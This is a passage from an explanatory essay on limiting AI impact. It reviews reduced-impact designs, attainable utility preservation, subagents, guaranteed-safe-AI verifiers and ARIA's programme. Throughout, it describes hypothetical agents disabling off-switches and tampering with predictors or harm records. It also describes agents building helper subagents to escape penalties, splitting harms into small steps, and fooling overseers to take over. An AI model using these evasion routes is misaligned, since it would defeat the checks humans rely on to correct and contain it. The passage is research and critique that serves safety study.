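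Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world with billions of variables, so these can be rough because others can make up for a bad one. There is only one *X*, so no other variable can make up for an error in it. Armstrong's master-and-disciple design, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, assumes that the AI has connected its concepts to the right parts of the physical world.

The agent's world model must also correctly identify which part of the world is the agent. In the standard theory of ideal agents, the agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through fixed channels, but a real agent is a computer made of the same materials as its environment. *Embedded Agency* suggests that such an agent might need a "bridging hypothesis" to connect what it knows about itself by introspection with its model of the physical world, though the paper also expresses doubt about whether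 this is the right structure. If an agent running on one of two identical computers believed it was on the other, it would compare worlds with the wrong machine switched off.

### Imagining that the signal failed

An agent that has found the right wire must still work out what would have happened if the signal had failed. Suppose the noisy gas blocks the signal one time in a million, and a power cut stops it one time in 10,000. If the signal fails, the cause is about 100 times as likely to be a power cut as the gas. The baseline would therefore almost always be a world with a power cut, and the agent would be penalised for differences from that world, such as the lights being on.

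*Embedded Agency* gives a similar example. An agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects the other effects of damaged circuits if it goes right, so it keeps going left for a bad reason. Giving an event a small probability lets the agent calculate what would follow from it, but the answer may describe a very odd world.

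Designers could specify that the gas blocked the signal. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention asking what *X* causes instead of what it is evidence for, although they use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity. Either change would remove the power cut from the baseline, but not people's second attempt, because the failed signal causes that attempt.

If the AI is certain to take over once it runs, and people have a 95% chance of trying again, the probability of a takeover is 1 given *X* and 0.95 given ¬*X*, a difference of only 0.05. The master-and-disciple design makes failure much less surprising, because the code has a 50% chance of getting through. People would have no reason to doubt the odds, but they might still want to try again.

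### When the agent's concepts change

A reference that is correct at first can go wrong as the agent learns. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent finds that its goal uses concepts that don't fit the real world. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined an AI that learns about paperclips in a place where everything is metal, so it defines a paperclip only by its shape. When it later discovers that water can freeze into that shape, it makes paperclips out of ice and puts out the Sun to stop them melting.

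An agent's idea of impact can change in the same way. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and no longer thinks private blasphemy matters much.

Armstrong's master-and-disciple design is particularly vulnerable to changes in physics, because it uses general relativity to define which part of the future the penalty covers. A commenter suggested that the AI might build a wormhole or a faster-than-light drive to exploit gaps in that definition. Armstrong conceded that the design fails if the AI can break physics as people understand it, but he thought the same was true of any AI's goal.

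Another commenter objected that he wouldn't start hurting people if he discovered new physics, and asked why a well-designed AI would. Armstrong answered that evolution gave people messy values that can withstand such surprises, whereas a designed utility function depends on formal descriptions that may stop making sense. Someone else proposed defining goals in the terms people ordinarily think in, so that they could be met whatever the underlying physics. *Embedded Agency* gives the same reason why human values survive changes in physics, but leaves open what happens if the everyday concepts change too. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables describe everyday things such as wires and stock exchanges, so they should survive new physics better than a list of particles would.

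Naiff and Goel suggest waiting until the agent has a world model, then training a separate model on human ratings to recognise high impact, without changing the world model. This would protect the concept of high impact only until the agent learned something new, and they warn that the agent might learn to exploit the separate model's mistakes.

### Would a smarter agent do less?

Armstrong's master-and-disciple design also assumes that the AI can't "unravel chaos". He surrounds the box with a large mass of antimatter gas in chaotic motion. The master AI would have to solve the equations for the gas precisely to work out how a paperclip inside the box would affect the later world. If it can't, its forecast is the same with or without the paperclip, and the penalty is zero.

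A master that forecasts better than its designers expected would penalise even a harmless disciple, so it would be more likely to do nothing. Armstrong called this a "great security feature".

His claim depends on the penalty weight μ. Suppose a quiet disciple has a 99% chance of making its paperclip and a takeover makes success certain. If every future counts equally, the differences in probability add up to 2 for a takeover, which is the maximum, and 0 for doing nothing.

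| Master's forecasting | Penalty for the quiet plan, before weighting | Quiet plan, μ = 1 | Takeover, μ = 1 | Quiet plan, μ = 0.4 | Takeover, μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 0.02 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Better | 1.2 | −0.21 | −1 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Nearly perfect | 2 | −1.01 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

With a weight of 1, Armstrong is right, and the better forecaster does nothing. With a weight of 0.4, the AI makes its paperclip quietly until its forecasts are nearly perfect, then takes over. At the expected level of ability, both versions choose the quiet plan, so designers couldn't tell from the AI's behaviour which version they had.

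Better forecasting also helps an AI cancel its effects. In the middle row, with a weight of 1, the quiet plan scores −0.21. If the disciple could go outside and nudge the gas so that the unweighted penalty fell from 1.2 to 0.3, the plan would score 0.69. The smarter AI would then do more than the less capable one. Armstrong's claim is reasonable if the AI's forecasts are all that improves, but an AI that forecasts better will usually plan better too.

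Poor forecasting is dangerous if the penalty counts only predictable changes. The AI then avoids a penalty for small accidental effects, but also for a large effect it failed to foresee.

### Changing the predictor

The agent calculates *R* with its own predictor, so it might lower its penalty by changing the predictor instead of its behaviour. One commenter on Armstrong's post described an AI that alters its probability module to output zero for every event. Every difference between the two forecasts is then zero, so the AI can take over without a penalty.

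Whether this works depends on what *R* refers to. If *R* refers to whatever number a certain device produces, the agent gains by altering the device. The agent gains nothing that way if *R* refers to the result of a particular calculation, just as painting a new number on a calculator's display doesn't change the sum of 7 and 5. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want designers to define the predictor abstractly, rather than as a particular physical device. Armstrong's earlier post does this by writing the predictor's code into the definition of *R*.

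The abstract definition also has to cover everything that feeds into the predictor. Suppose a program cleans up the camera images before the predictor receives them. If the definition leaves this program out, the agent could make the program erase new factories from the images, and the predictor would report no change even though it was working correctly.

Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. They also warn that an agent will try to change its goal if that goal isn't a true utility function. The goal *U* = *u* − μ*R* isn't a true utility function if *R* depends on the agent's current probabilities as well as on the world. Putting fixed code in the definition solves this.

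However, an agent can learn to predict effects that a predictor fixed in its utility function can't, and it could then cause them without a penalty. The commenter who favoured building in the predictor thought it would hardly matter if the AI learned to predict chaotic systems, since the original predictor still couldn't. But suppose the AI learns that opening a vent at noon gives a hurricane a 90% chance of hitting a certain city. If the original predictor puts the chance at one in 1,000 whether the vent is open or shut, the AI can aim the hurricane at the city without a penalty.

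The agent can't surpass Armstrong's ideal observer, *P*, but it has to use its own predictor, *P*′, to estimate what *P* would conclude. It therefore has to assign probabilities to the results of calculations it can't carry out, a problem that *Embedded Agency* calls logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If a reasoner starts without this knowledge and simply updates on each new proof, its beliefs may swing wildly. Logical induction is an early attempt at a better method. Even if *P*′ wrongly rated only one takeover plan in a million as undetectable, an agent that searched through many millions of plans would probably find such a plan.

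| What *R* refers to | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|
| The output of a physical device | The agent alters the device |
| The result of a fixed program | The agent learns to cause effects that the program can't predict |
| The conclusion of an ideal observer | The agent misjudges what the observer would conclude |

Naiff and Goel think an agent has more reason to tamper with its world model than with its reward signal, because changing the model can also help it achieve goals in the real world. Designers can't simply forbid the agent to change its world model, since it does so whenever it learns.

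### An agent inside its own model

To forecast the world given *X*, the agent has to forecast its own decisions, which depend on the forecast. *Embedded Agency* shows how this can go wrong with an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program, looks for proofs about what it would get from each choice, and acts on the first proof it finds.

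If the agent proved the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, any statement that provably has this property is itself provable, so given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

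A low-impact agent needs sensible estimates for many plans it will never carry out. It might wrongly conclude that a harmless plan would be a disaster, never try it, and so never get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

The agent is also much smaller than the world, so none of its hypotheses can describe the world in full detail. Many proofs about learning agents, including those for the boxed episodic agent, assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. If none is, the agent's probabilities may never converge, may not match actual frequencies and may lead it to mistake what causes what. An impact penalty is especially sensitive to such errors because it may depend on whether a steelworks has a 5.0% or a 5.2% chance of changing owners.

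### Keeping the world model separate

Designers could prevent some of this tampering by separating the part that learns about the world from the part that acts. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, proposed an early design with two agents. The first only watches while many simpler, safe AI systems interact with people. It then looks for the program *q* that maximises

*P*(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|),

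where *h* is everything it has observed and |*q*| is the program's length in bits. The formula favours programs that explain the observations well, and each extra bit of length divides a program's score by four. The agent reports the best program as its world model.

Hibbard proved that this agent has no reason to do anything else. It makes its report after all the observations are in, so the report can't change them, and it doesn't predict what people will do with the report. The second agent then uses the model to act in the world. But Hibbard wants the second agent to learn a new model regularly, perhaps at every step. Its actions, unlike the first agent's, would then influence the observations used to learn the next model.

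Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of designs with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the model and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure

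Some researchers want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. For example, a model might predict only that a robot's arm will stop within 10 centimetres of its target. If the nearest vase is 15 centimetres from the target, the verifier can show that the arm won't hit it, even without an exact prediction of where the arm will stop.

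Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the field to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

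### A limit on the probability of harm

A verifier could also allow for doubt about which world model is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members each have a theory of the world, one of which is correct. The highest estimate of harm from any member is always at least as high as the correct one, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore also consider how plausible each theory is, and choose the one with the highest value of

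(probability of the theory, given the data) × (probability of harm, according to the theory).

They use that theory's estimate of harm as the limit. Suppose an agent proposes an action and there are three theories.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 40% | 0.100 |
| C | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

Theory B has the highest product, so the verifier assumes a 40% chance of harm, while a weighted average of the theories would give about 15%. The 40% estimate is high enough if A or B is true, but too low if C is. But a true theory tends to become more probable with more data. If C's probability rose to 0.6, C would have the highest product, and the verifier would assume a 90% chance of harm.

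Bengio and colleagues proved that the estimate eventually stays high enough if the data are independent samples from a fixed source and the true theory starts with a probability above zero. Once the true theory is the most probable, the chosen theory can't be more probable than it. The chosen theory's probability multiplied by its predicted harm is still at least as high as the true theory's, so it must predict at least as much harm.

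The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. An agent's observations aren't independent, since each action affects what the agent sees next, but the paper also derives limits for data of this kind. In general, its limits hold only with some probability, and tighter limits are less certain. If none of the theories is true, the data best support those that come closest overall, but a theory could match almost all of the data and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

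The method needs a source of information about harm, even though designers don't have to write down what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave finding that source to future work, but they describe how an agent might tamper with it. If a record of harm is normally accurate but fails in some unusual situations, the agent can try to cause one of them so that the record shows no harm when harm has occurred.

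### From gatekeepers to secure software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed research on separate world models with £59 million. ARIA (2025) planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would use a formal world model of one application, such as a power grid, to manage the risks of other AI agents. Some of the teams ARIA funds are working on the mathematics for representing different kinds of uncertainty and for making models err on the side of caution.

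In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop machine learning for the programme and moved the £18 million to software tools for building models and checking proofs. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without that team.

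In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis of May 2026, Ammann also considered timely international agreement on using gatekeepers "less likely". The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects with £22 million in funding to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the existing projects will finish. In one of these, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

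The change makes the modelling problem much easier, because a program's code already describes most of what the program can do. Ammann also points to a good precedent, seL4, which is a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Success in cybersecurity would be good evidence that AI can speed up proofs, but weak evidence that anyone can model a whole economy well enough to limit an agent's impact on it.

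### Can anyone model enough of the world?

A proof shows only that a system is safe according to the model. If the model of a room omits a vase, a robot proven safe can still break it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They also expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent, and they argue that this makes tests unreliable, but it also counts against models based on past experience.

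Making the model more cautious helps only up to a point. If the model allowed the robot's arm to stop anywhere within a metre of its target, the verifier would reject nearly every useful movement in a crowded room. For an AI that advises the public, a cautious model would have to allow for almost anything people might do with its advice.

A separate model can also become outdated, just as a predictor with fixed code can. An agent that knows more than the verifier might find a plan whose harm the model can't represent. Ammann's programme includes monitoring for this by checking, while the system runs, whether new observations agree with the model. This should catch gradual problems, such as a power grid that responds more slowly than expected, but is much less useful when the first unexpected observation is the disaster itself.

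For areas such as climate and epidemics, where researchers may be unsure what causes what, Ammann suggests checking models for consistency instead of correctness. That could make scientific models easier to examine, but consistency checks are not enough for an impact limit, because a consistent model can still be wrong about what an agent's actions will do.

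## Meeting the limit and still doing harm

An agent can predict its effects correctly, without tampering with its predictor, and still meet its limit in a way the designers never wanted. It might give the dangerous work to a machine whose abilities the penalty doesn't count, or do many small harms that each add very little to the penalty.

### A helper outside the penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in what the agent itself could achieve, so it may miss the abilities of a subagent (another agent that the first one builds or directs). Armstrong gives an example in the blog post *Appendix*. A robot stands at one end of a very long corridor and earns a reward when a robot presses a blue button at the other end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and any robot that enters one gains the permanent ability to teleport anywhere, which makes it very powerful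 in this small world.

The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which robots can get to only by teleporting. A robot two moves from a teleporter needs two moves and a jump, so with γ at 0.9 its Q-value for the red button is about 0.9³, or 0.73. Moving one step closer raises the value to 0.81. So far the penalty works as intended, because if its weight is high, the robot avoids any change in the Q-value by zigzagging down the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter.

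Suppose the robot can build a helper from parts lying nearby. The robot stays two moves from a teleporter while it works, and its own fastest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so its measured ability doesn't change. The robot then stands still for ever, while the helper enters the alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it. Suppose γ is 0.99, the walk takes 100 turns, and the helper takes ten turns to build and three to reach the button. A reward of 1 point is then worth 0.37 if the robot walks and 0.88 if it builds the helper.

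The helper could also keep the robot's measured ability steady afterwards, for example by committing to take the robot to the red button after a suitable delay if the robot ever asks, which it never does. Turner replied that the main challenge left in impact measurement was an agent's ability to separate its measured power from its real power.

### Which penalties a helper can defeat

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) compares several penalties and baselines. The table lists its conclusions on whether a helper can neutralise each one.

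| What the penalty covers | Stepwise inaction | Doing nothing from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the outside world | Yes | No |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

Stepwise inaction fails in every row because it compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing, so the two are identical and the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. Inaction rollouts, which simulate a future in which the agent stays idle, restore some protection. If the agent is idle in both the simulated and real futures, the helper can't tell them apart, so it can't behave well only in the simulated one. Armstrong concludes that the helper then faces roughly the restrictions in the right-hand column.

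Penalising an agent for gains in its own abilities leaves a large gap, because the agent can act through a helper. Suppose a short corridor to the blue button passes close to a red button, and the agent is penalised whenever it could reach the red button faster than at the start. The agent has to take a longer route, but a helper can use the corridor because the penalty measures only how fast the agent could reach the red button. This works only if the agent gives up control of the helper. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south!", the agent would have gained the ability to get the red button pressed.

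The rule still limits what the helper can do. If the helper were about to roll over the red button, the agent could get the button pressed by waiting, so the agent's measured ability would rise. A rule against being able to press the button has therefore become a weaker rule against pressing it. Similarly, an AUP agent that must not become able to seize a steelworks could build a machine that can seize one, provided the machine's actions don't change the agent's own auxiliary Q-values.

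A penalty on losses works better. If the agent gives its legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and receives a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by keeping the helper obedient, but then it has kept its ability to reach the button. Relative reachability, which penalises only losses, therefore still serves its main purpose. But Naiff and Goel point out that a very powerful agent can do great damage and still be able to achieve its goals. For example, it could smash every vase in a city and still be able to replace them if it owned a factory that could make identical ones.

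AUP penalises both gains and losses, so the helper has to meet more conditions. Armstrong compares this to keeping very little cash in his pocket while carrying a bank card. He expects a capable agent to satisfy the conditions for many auxiliary goals at once, because he found ways to do so by hand for a single goal. He hasn't shown that this is always possible, and a large, varied set of goals should make it harder.

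The same trick can work without a helper. AUP estimates what the agent could do if it switched to an auxiliary goal, so the agent can lower the estimate by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that locks its wheels so it can't turn while moving can drive straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. Naiff and Goel note that people can also serve as helpers if the agent persuades them to do its work.

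### Attempted repairs

The obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities along with the agent's, but designers would first have to define a helper. Armstrong imagines the agent sending a boulder down the corridor. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn makes little sense, and a machine with a fixed program can't choose to act differently either. One commenter considered removing the comparison with doing nothing from the AUP formula, but expected that the agent would then keep people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish a person from a helper.

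The same commenter gave the example of a couple whose son breaks a vase. The parents' responsibility depends on his age and much else, and the commenter doubted that any simple measure could settle such questions. *SafeLife 1.0* acknowledges that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causation and moral responsibility. Turner called responsibility a red herring and replied that simple measures already worked in complex environments. The experiments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* support his claim about side effects, but they didn't test whether an agent would build a helper.

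Turner's own repair was to make the agent's task its only auxiliary goal. An agent wants power in order to do better at its task, he reasoned, so designers can penalise it for becoming better able to do that. The agent can't hide such a gain by restricting itself, because the restriction would also hold back its task. In his final version, the penalty is

μ × max(*V*(after the action) − *V*(after doing nothing), 0) ÷ (*V*(now) − *Q*(doing nothing)).

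Here *V* is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on its task from then on, and the denominator is how much of that it would lose by idling for one step. When this loss is close to zero, as it is for an agent that still has time to disable its off-switch, dividing by it makes even a small gain count heavily. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent using AUP without planning disabled the switch at any weight up to 1, while an agent using the new formula did so only at weights up to 0.125.

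Armstrong described a helper that gets around this version too, though Turner credits someone else with first noticing the problem. The helper is programmed to hold the agent back for one turn and then pursue the task if the agent finishes building it on time, but to pursue the task at once if the agent finishes a turn late. At every stage of construction, the agent expects the same reward whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn, so building never counts as a gain. Once the helper is running, the agent idles and incurs no penalty.

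Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the underlying idea was clear. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or switch to a better source of steel. Turner agreed these were good questions but still thought the idea had some merit.

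Krakovna objected that the new penalty can't prevent ordinary side effects, since breaking a vase doesn't make the agent better at its task. She proposed a test in which an agent could do nothing, put a strawberry on a plate, or put it there while taking over the world. A good penalty should, at some weight, make the agent deliver the strawberry harmlessly. She suspected that under this one the agent would switch straight from doing nothing to taking over the world as the penalty's weight was lowered.

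An agent can't get around Armstrong and Levinstein's variables by restricting itself, because they register a change no matter who causes it. The overseer scores in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* needn't refer to the agent's abilities either, so a helper has to fool the overseers instead. But one critic of Turner's work imagined a helper built only to keep Turner's measure steady while it consumed the universe. It might take only starlight that nobody would have collected, replace whatever else it used, and surrender its resources to anyone it obstructed. Turner answered that releasing such a helper would change how well an arbitrary agent could achieve its goals, and the critic replied that the helper could cancel those changes too. Turner's answer is sound for a careless helper but doesn't address one that knows the formula.

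### Many agents, each within its limit

A limit on each agent doesn't necessarily limit what all of them do together. If 1,000 agents each add an independent 0.1% chance of a blackout, the total chance is about 63%. Turner, discussing his criteria for impact measures, wanted the combined impact of several agents never to exceed the sum of their separate allowances. These agents meet that condition, because their allowances add up to 100%, but a 63% chance of a blackout isn't safe.

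Agents can together cause harm even if each one's measured impact is zero. Suppose a power grid fails when more than 1,000 extra machines connect to it, and 1,200 agents connect one each. If any one agent had never run, the other 1,199 would still have brought down the grid. Each agent therefore compares two worlds that both contain a blackout, and none receives a penalty for it.

Designers could use a single signal to start all 1,200 agents, so that the baseline contained none of them. But if each agent chose separately, the grid would fail whatever any one of them did. Every plan would then carry the same penalty for the blackout, so the penalty wouldn't affect the agent's choice. For the penalty to work, the agents would have to choose a common policy, which is more plausible for copies of one program than for the products of 1,200 competing companies.

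A single agent can also divide a large change into small ones. If a rule forbids any action with an *R* above 0.01, the agent might buy a steelworks 1% at a time. Under stepwise inaction, each purchase becomes part of the baseline for the next. Adding up the penalties deals with this, since 100 purchases at 0.01 each carry the same total penalty as one purchase at 1.

Adding up penalties doesn't stop an agent from committing a small wrong that is worth more to it than the penalty. If lying to a customer gains the agent 0.002 points and costs 0.001, it will lie to every customer it can. Turner accepted that AUP would allow some bad acts, and wanted people to be able to recover from them. An AUP agent receives only a slight penalty for breaking a vase that people can easily replace. Someone objected that people had originally wanted impact measures to prevent temporary harm. Turner regarded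 preventing such harm as a bonus rather than the main purpose.

### Shah's three-way conflict

In the same discussion, Shah argued that a measure of impact must depend on human values, fail to prevent some catastrophe, or stop the AI from doing anything useful. He asked Turner to imagine that people had cared enormously about being better than machines at Go. AlphaGo's victory would then have been a catastrophe, but a measure with no information about values would have counted it only as placing a few stones on a board.

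He also pointed out that a penalty of 2 for every action except doing nothing would keep an agent idle for ever if its task score never exceeded 1. Shah thought this penalty met almost all of Turner's criteria, which did not require the agent to do its job.

The claim about values is plausible for small harms. Suppose a cleaning robot can empty one of two jars of cloudy liquid, one containing dishwater and the other the last sample of a vaccine strain. The penalty gives the robot little reason to prefer emptying the dishwater unless somebody has told it what people want from the jars, or one of its auxiliary goals happens to need the vaccine.

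Turner thought large harms were different, because real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many kinds of goal. A low-impact agent could beat people at Go and still leave them able to switch it off and recover. A commenter suggested the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, which a single event would defeat for good. Turner doubted that people's goals were so absolute. He argued that people want less suffering, but wouldn't consider the universe permanently spoiled if they learned of one case in the distant past. This seems right about most goals, but it does little to address the harm to the victims of that single event.

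Turner also challenged his critics to describe a terrible catastrophe with a low objective impact, and said he had yet to see one. Krakovna later gave a counterexample to the version of his penalty that applies when an agent gets better at its own task. An AI earns its reward by designing viruses in a laboratory, and one of them accidentally escapes and kills most people. If the pandemic makes the AI no better at designing viruses, its penalty is zero, even though it would be penalised for reading a biology textbook.

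The example is weaker against other measures. A pandemic would change Armstrong and Levinstein's variables, such as electricity use, prices and shipping. AUP with random auxiliary goals would register the pandemic if the AI needed living people for some of those goals, but might miss it if the laboratory could run without people. Turner's reply therefore depends on which measure the designers choose, and his failure to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence than a proof.

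Whether a safe limit would permit useful work depends on the task. Fetching a box changes very little, so a penalty on impact can allow it and still forbid a takeover. Vaccinating a billion people changes as much as many disasters do. Another participant wanted AI to help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the risks of other AI. That participant thought the most likely disaster was the world gradually changing faster than people can understand, which need not involve more impact than the help people asked for.

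Turner answered that a limit on how much each agent can change the world would at least slow this process. He also hoped that limited AIs could help people solve the harder problem of aligning AI with human values by answering technical questions, although he admitted that using the answers would not be low impact. Shah's argument is therefore strong against the claim that a value-free limit would make very ambitious projects safe, but much weaker against using such a limit for modest tasks.

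Turner has since withdrawn his endorsement of the criteria they were debating. In 2020 he defined impact on a person as a change in that person's ability to get what they want, and shifted his attention to preventing AI agents from gaining power. He thought it 70% likely that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they reward power-seeking. If so, he thought it 85% likely that an ideal version of AUP would prevent catastrophe. These estimates put the chance that both are true at about 60%, but he gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

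Shah remained unconvinced in 2020. He argued that an agent has its own goal, so designers need a reason to think that limiting its ability to pursue that goal will protect people's ability to pursue theirs. The limit might work by keeping the agent's power low, but he doubted that it would unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

### Is "no side effects" a simple request?

Naiff and Goel relate low impact to a problem posed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate and do nothing else. The task needs technology far beyond what people have, so an AI that did it would be powerful as well as restrained.

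One researcher suspected that "nothing else" is the harder part to specify. The concept of an agent's utility function may have a fairly short mathematical definition, which an AI might use to work out what people want. "Undesirable side effects" has no such definition, because "undesirable" covers a great many human preferences. If so, designers might find it easier to give an AI human values than to limit it to a task involving strawberries.

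Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that people can't show an AI what they would want in situations far outside their experience, and that a very intelligent system could fool those who judged its answers. A supporter of his view added that the designers of the first very powerful AI may have only a year or two before someone else builds a dangerous one. In that time they might be able to specify a limited task, but not human values in full. The short deadline is a reason to try the limited task first, but it doesn't show that anyone can specify that task.

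The supporter also suggested limiting what the AI thinks about, for example to one small volume of space, so that designers wouldn't have to define impact. A critic answered that an AI building tiny machines inside a one-metre cube might release as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon. The supporter then proposed a less intelligent system, perhaps in Antarctica, that people would monitor. People have a better chance of containing waste heat than a plan designed to get past them, but nobody in the discussion knew how to control an AI's thoughts this precisely.

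Naiff and Goel give other reasons why it might be easier to teach an AI what counts as impact than what people value. If designers forbid any impact above a threshold, the measure needs to be accurate only for actions below it. If the threshold is 1, it doesn't matter whether the AI rates a war at 900 or 9,000. However, a war wrongly rated at 0.5 would be allowed, and a maximiser that searches many plans will tend to find such errors if they help with its task.

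They also propose combining people's opinions cautiously, by treating an action as having the highest impact anyone assigns to it. This protects minorities, but it becomes very restrictive in a large population. If each of a million people had an independent one-in-a-million chance of mistaking a harmless action for a disaster, somebody would block it 63% of the time.

### What an imperfect limit adds

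A limit that sometimes fails can still help if it tends to fail in different cases from the agent's goal. Suppose a goal has a 10% chance of being dangerously wrong and a limit has a 50% chance of failing to contain the result. If the failures are independent, the limit cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%.

Turner wanted a value-free measure partly because one mistake can defeat both the goal and the limit if designers base them on the same model of human values. In the example, the chance of disaster would then stay close to 10%. Information about values helps a limit recognise harm, but it also makes the limit more likely to fail when the goal does.

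Nayebi makes AUP only one of five layers, so a helper that escaped AUP might still violate one of the others. But the layers aren't fully independent, because a single agent takes all of them into account when it chooses a plan. An agent that has found a way around one layer may find a plan that gets around several, so multiplying their separate failure rates would underestimate the chance that they all fail.

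### Would a trained agent hold the penalty?

Most of this work assumes that an agent pursues the score its designers write down. Lindner and colleagues make this assumption explicit, considering only side effects that would still occur if a perfect method found the best policy for a given reward. They leave aside those caused by the learning algorithm.

Turner later criticised his own posts on AUP for treating rewards as if they specified an agent's goal. He argues that in many training methods, a reward works more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. Designers who subtract μ*R* during training therefore can't assume that the finished agent will try to keep *R* low. A robot that loses points for breaking vases might learn to avoid side effects, to avoid shiny objects, or to follow the routes that worked in its training rooms, and its behaviour in those rooms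 would look the same in all three cases.

Designers can instead apply the penalty when the agent acts, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. The model that proposes the actions then doesn't need to have learned caution. This works well if the overseers can judge each action, but it doesn't help much if the model proposes a harmless-looking program that contains a helper agent.

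The objection also weakens part of the case for limits. If training doesn't reliably produce an agent whose goal includes the penalty, it may not produce one that single-mindedly maximises paperclips either. But designers who don't know what goal their agent has learned still have reason to limit what it can do, and a penalty applied from outside doesn't depend on that goal.

### Unlimited agents built by others

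Even a perfect limit restricts only the agents that have it. If 99 developers out of 100 use one, the last developer's agent can still seize the steelworks. A limited agent may also have a reason not to stop the seizure. The seizure would have happened if the limited agent had never run, so preventing it would count as a large impact.

Competition may discourage developers from using limits at all. A commenter on Turner's work worried that AUP would prevent an AI from gaining power either for itself or for its user, so people would prefer AIs without it. Turner replied that the ideal version doesn't directly penalise gains in the user's power, though it might discourage them indirectly. But a company whose AI rejects profitable plans still loses business to one whose AI accepts them.

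The participant who feared gradual loss of control thought low impact would be most useful if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and worried mainly about doing so by accident. The participant considered such an agreement unlikely and unprecedented. Those who favour a limited first task hope it could give people time by stopping others from building something dangerous. But stopping every other developer would change the world a great deal, so designers would have to exempt that effect from the limit or leave the job to people.
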